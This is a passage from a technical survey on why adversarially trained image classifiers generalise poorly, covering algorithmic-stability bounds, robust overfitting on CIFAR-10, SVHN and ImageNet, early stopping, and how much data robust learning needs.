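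These theorems remove a general guarantee for deep networks but do not show that adversarial training must fail. The class with holes is artificial. Plain minimisation works if the set of worst-case zero-one losses itself has finite VC dimension, and Yin and colleagues cite a proof that an adversary does not raise the VC dimension of linear classifiers. Bagging also requires exact minimisation of the worst-case zero-one loss, which nobody can do for a large network.

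### How kinks make training less stable

Another bound on the gap comes from how much the trained model would change if one training example were different. An algorithm is uniformly stable with constant s if replacing any one training example changes the expected loss at any point by at most s. Hardt, Recht and Singer showed in 2016 that the expected generalisation gap is then at most s.

Two copies of stochastic gradient descent minimize a smooth, convex loss on training sets of n examples that differ in only one. A small enough step on a shared example never moves their parameters further apart. The parameters can separate only when training reaches the example that differs, which happens once in n steps on average. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of change in the parameters, each such step of size α adds at most 2Lα to the distance between them. After T steps, the expected distance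 is at most 2LαT/n, so the expected gap between training and test loss is at most 2L²αT/n, which shrinks as the training set grows.

The first part of this argument fails for worst-case losses because taking the supremum can make the loss non-smooth. A gradient step on the same example can then move two copies of the model farther apart. With the worst-case loss |θ| and a step size of 0.1, copies at 0.001 and −0.001 move to −0.099 and 0.099, so the distance between them grows from 0.002 to 0.198. With the smooth loss θ²/2, the distance would shrink to 0.0018.

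Xing, Song and Cheng, in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training* (2021), argued that this non-differentiability makes adversarial training less stable than ordinary training. The bound they used, which applies to general non-smooth losses, adds a term proportional to Lα√T to the distance between the copies. Xiao, Fan and colleagues, in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (2022), objected that this term does not depend on ε, so it stays large even as ε shrinks to zero.

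They used the inequality of Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, in which the gradient of the worst-case loss can jump by 2εB, where B limits how fast the parameter gradient changes with the input. Each step can then separate the copies by an extra 2εBα, and for convex losses

expected gap ≤ L(2εB + 2L/n) × (sum of the step sizes).

The first term grows throughout training and does not shrink with more data. At ε = 0 it disappears and the ordinary bound returns.

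Neither bound is always tighter. Up to constants, the extra distance after T steps is Lα√T in the older bound and 2εBαT in the newer one, so the newer term is larger once T exceeds (L/(2εB))². A typical 200-epoch CIFAR-10 run takes about 78,000 steps, and at that length the newer term is smaller only if 2εB is less than about L/280. Both bounds are also the same for easy and hard data. As *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) points out, uniform stability does not depend on the data distribution.

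### Robust overfitting

A network's robustness on new images can get worse while its robustness on the training images is still improving. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) called this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. They trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with ten-step PGD and divided the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150. The robust test error of a wide residual network dropped to 43.2% shortly after the first reduction, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the robust training error kept falling.

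The table compares the checkpoint that had the lowest robust test error with the model at the end of training. Attacks are ℓ∞ unless marked otherwise. SVHN is a dataset of house-number photos.

| Data and radius | Robust error, best (%) | Robust error, final (%) | Clean error, best checkpoint (%) | Clean error, final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
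| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 11.3 | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 37.0 | 50.5 |

On the three smaller datasets, clean error fell slightly while robust error under ℓ∞ attacks rose by 6.6 to 8.2 points, so someone watching only the clean error would have kept training. On ImageNet, where Rice and colleagues continued training a published network, clean error rose too and the results were noisy. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, robust overfitting appears under the same attack used in training and cannot be detected from the training images.

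Early stopping recovers most of the lost robust accuracy. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues chose the checkpoint using 1,000 held-out images and obtained a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint on the test set. Early stopping also accounts for much of the apparent progress in training methods. With the same architecture and the same 20-step attack, early-stopped PGD training had a robust error of 42.3%, slightly lower than the 43.4% reported for TRADES. That TRADES result also came from an early checkpoint, and the error rose to 50.6% when Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end.

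Other common remedies did no better. The table gives the robust error of ResNet-18 for each method at its best setting. Cutout hides a random patch of each image, and mixup trains on blends of two images.

| Remedy | Best checkpoint (%) | End of training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 penalty | 48.6 | 53.0 |
| ℓ2 penalty | 46.4 | 55.2 |
| Cutout | 46.7 | 48.8 |
| Mixup | 46.3 | 49.1 |
| 500,000 extra images | 40.2 | 47.1 |

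With the ℓ1 penalty, which the complexity bounds favour, the best checkpoint was worse than the best checkpoint from any other method tested. Using a smaller network did not prevent robust overfitting, which occurred at every width that Rice and colleagues tried, and wider networks had lower robust error.

### Competing explanations

Xiao and colleagues bound the generalisation gap and attribute robust overfitting to a term in the bound that grows during training. The optimisation error falls as this term rises, so there is a best time to stop training. Averaging the weights over training halves the bound. When they trained networks at a constant learning rate with ε from 2 to 10 (out of 255), robust test accuracy fell faster at larger ε, which is consistent with the bound.

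The convex bound fits the timing in Rice and colleagues' experiments less well. In this bound, the gap grows with the sum of the step sizes. With their CIFAR-10 schedule, about 95% of that sum accumulates before the learning rate is first reduced, but most of the damage comes afterwards. The bound could still account for this if the network became much more sensitive to its inputs late in training, but Xiao and colleagues treat that sensitivity as a constant.

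*Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training* (2025) instead attributes the poor generalization to the sign function in PGD. If one network has an input gradient of 0.001 at some pixel and a nearly identical network has −0.001, a signed step moves the pixel in opposite directions. Small differences between networks therefore become large differences between their training examples. The sign function cannot be the whole cause, because ℓ2 attacks normally step along the gradient itself, and ℓ2 training overfits too. Robust error on CIFAR-10 rose less with ℓ2 training than with ℓ∞ training, by 2.7 points compared with 8.2, but this may not be due to the sign function, because the two kinds of perturbation are not equally hard to defend against.

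A shortage of data is a simpler explanation for robust overfitting than the surrogate loss. Rice and colleagues' experiment with 500,000 extra images supports it, because they saw no severe robust overfitting in that run. The run's robust error varied a lot from epoch to epoch, which explains most of the difference between the best checkpoint and the final average. Robey and colleagues blame the surrogate instead, and claim that BETA training eliminates robust overfitting.

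### How much data is enough

Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that robust learning can need far more data than ordinary learning. For two well-separated Gaussian classes in d dimensions, classifying clean inputs takes a constant number of examples, but robust classification under ℓ∞ attacks takes a number proportional to √d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so √d is about 55.

*Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* describes in more detail how the minimised training risk varies between samples when the learner may choose any measurable classifier. Its first central limit theorem shows that this risk, minus its expected value and multiplied by √n, tends to a normal distribution, so random variation shrinks like 1/√n in any dimension. But the expected value is below the true minimum, because a classifier fitted to the sample can exploit its peculiarities, and the theorem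 does not limit this bias. A second theorem removes the bias by adding noise to the data, but it then describes the risk on the noisy data.

The bound on the fitted classifier's excess risk shrinks slowly, like n^(−1/d) for d of at least 3, where n is the number of training examples and d is the dimension of the input. With 784 inputs, halving the bound would take 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, times as many examples. If the data lay on a 20-dimensional set, it would still take about a million times as many. These are worst-case rates for unrestricted classifiers, so a network whose architecture suits the data may need far fewer examples.

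The theorems also replace the hard limit ε with a penalty that rises smoothly with distance, because with a hard limit the minimum risk can jump when the data change slightly. Suppose three equally common classes are at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the adversary can move each by an ℓ1 distance of 1. It can bring all three to the origin, where any classifier is wrong two-thirds of the time. If the third class moves even slightly away from the origin, the adversary can merge only the first two, and the lowest possible error falls to one-third.

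In practice, large amounts of extra data have helped considerably. The 500,000 extra images in the experiments of Rice and colleagues helped even though they were labeled by an ordinary classifier rather than by people. The 300 million synthetic images used to train the leading RobustBench network probably helped too, although that network also differs from earlier ones in size and training method.

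With very little data, adversarial training can reduce robust accuracy. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023) proved this in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* for high-dimensional linear classification with noiseless data, and found the same effect on standard image datasets. The effect occurs with perceptible attacks that remove information about the class, such as covering part of an object.

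A simple linear case shows how this can happen. Suppose one input, the signal, equals 3 for class +1 and −3 for class −1, and the adversary can move it by 2. The other inputs are noise, but the training set is so small that some direction in the noise separates it with a margin of 3. Ordinary training for the largest margin gives the signal and this noise direction equal weight. The attack reduces the signal's margin to 1, so adversarial training gives the signal a third of the noise direction's weight.

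The noise direction doesn't help classify new data. If new data vary along it with standard deviation 1, the adversarial error is 15.9% after ordinary training and 36.9% after adversarial training. With enough training examples, no noise direction separates the training set, so both methods use only the signal and the adversarial error falls to zero.
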